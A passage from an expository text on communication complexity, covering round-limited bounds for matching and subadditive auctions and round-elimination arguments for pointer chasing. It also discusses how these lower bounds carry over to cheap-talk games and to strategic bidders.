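| | Matching, $n$ people | Subadditive bidders, $m$ items |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable in $r$ rounds (Dobzinski and colleagues) | $n^{1/(r+1)}$ | $r\cdot m^{1/(r+1)}$ |
| Impossible to beat in $r$ rounds | $n^{1/5^{r+1}}$ (Alon and colleagues) | $m^{1/(2r+1)}/r$ (Assadi) |
| Rounds needed for a good allocation | Between $\log\log n$ and $\log n$ | Between $\log m/\log\log m$ and $\log m$ |

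Assadi's bound applies to estimating the total value of the best allocation. A procedure that finds a good allocation can estimate that value with one more round, in which each bidder states the value of their bundle. The last row therefore holds for finding allocations too.

### Pointer chasing

The proofs by Alon and colleagues and by Assadi use round elimination, which is easiest to see in a problem called pointer chasing. Alice and Bob each hold a list of $n$ entries, and each entry points to a position in the other's list. They start at the first entry in Alice's list and must find the position they reach after following $k$ pointers.

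If Alice speaks first, they can take turns announcing the next position. This takes $k$ rounds and about $k\log_2 n$ bits. With lists of about a million entries and four steps, it takes 80 bits. (A round here is a message from one player, not a simultaneous exchange.)

If Bob has to speak first, he doesn't know which of his entries will matter. In the simplest case, Bob's list contains $n$ digits, each zero or one, and Alice has to find out the digit at a position that only she knows. If Bob sends fewer than $n$ bits, two different lists must lead him to send the same message. The lists differ at some position, and if that is Alice's position, she can't tell which digit is right. So Bob needs $n$ bits, although about $\log_2 n$ would be enough if Alice could tell him the position first.

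For longer chases, suppose Bob begins with a message of $c$ bits, where $c$ is much smaller than $n$. On average the message gives at most $c/n$ bits of information about each of his entries, so it reveals almost nothing about the one that Alice's first pointer selects. Even if both players then learned where that pointer leads, they would face nearly the same problem with one fewer step and one fewer message, and Alice would now be the wrong player to speak first. Repeating the argument removes every message and leaves the players to guess. The proof also has to show that the small amounts of information revealed along the way remain small in total.

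*Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (Fischer, Oshman and colleagues, 2025) reviews the resulting bounds. If Bob speaks first and the players have $k$ rounds, a deterministic procedure needs on the order of $n-k\log n$ bits, and a randomised one at least on the order of $n/k+k$. With a million entries and four steps, both bounds are far more than 80 bits.

Fischer and colleagues also show that extra rounds do little to reduce communication. Even with no limit on rounds, the players need on the order of $k\log(n/k)$ bits if they accept a small chance of error. When $k$ is larger than $\sqrt n$, using $k-1$ rounds instead of $k$ makes little difference, because a procedure with $k-1$ rounds takes only about $k\log n$ bits.

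### Which results carry over

If messages could be any length, pointer chasing would take one round, because Alice and Bob have no reason to lie and could send each other their entire lists. In the forecasting game, by contrast, an honest sender could reveal the type with one bit, but a strategic sender needs two rounds to achieve the payoffs of 5 and 3, however long the messages are.

So neither kind of lower bound implies the other. Round elimination and dimartingale arguments are only analogous, in that both analyze a conversation one message at a time. Round elimination requires that one message reveal only a limited amount about the next pointer, whereas a dimartingale places no limit on how much the receiver can learn from one message.

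Every lower bound for a cheap-talk game still holds if the contract binds none of the receiver's decisions and makes no payments, because the game is then ordinary cheap talk. If the contract can set wages, as in Bester and Strausz's example, the wages change what each message is worth to the agent, so the lower bound needs a new proof.

The auction lower bounds for honest bidders also hold for selfish ones under the same limits on message length, because any procedure that makes selfish bidders honest would work at least as well with bidders who were already honest. The procedures that achieve good allocations with honest bidders may not work with selfish ones, who may gain by misreporting what they want. Dobzinski and colleagues left open whether a procedure that keeps bidders honest can come within a polylogarithmic factor of the best allocation in about $\log n$ rounds, even for a narrower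 class of subadditive bidders.
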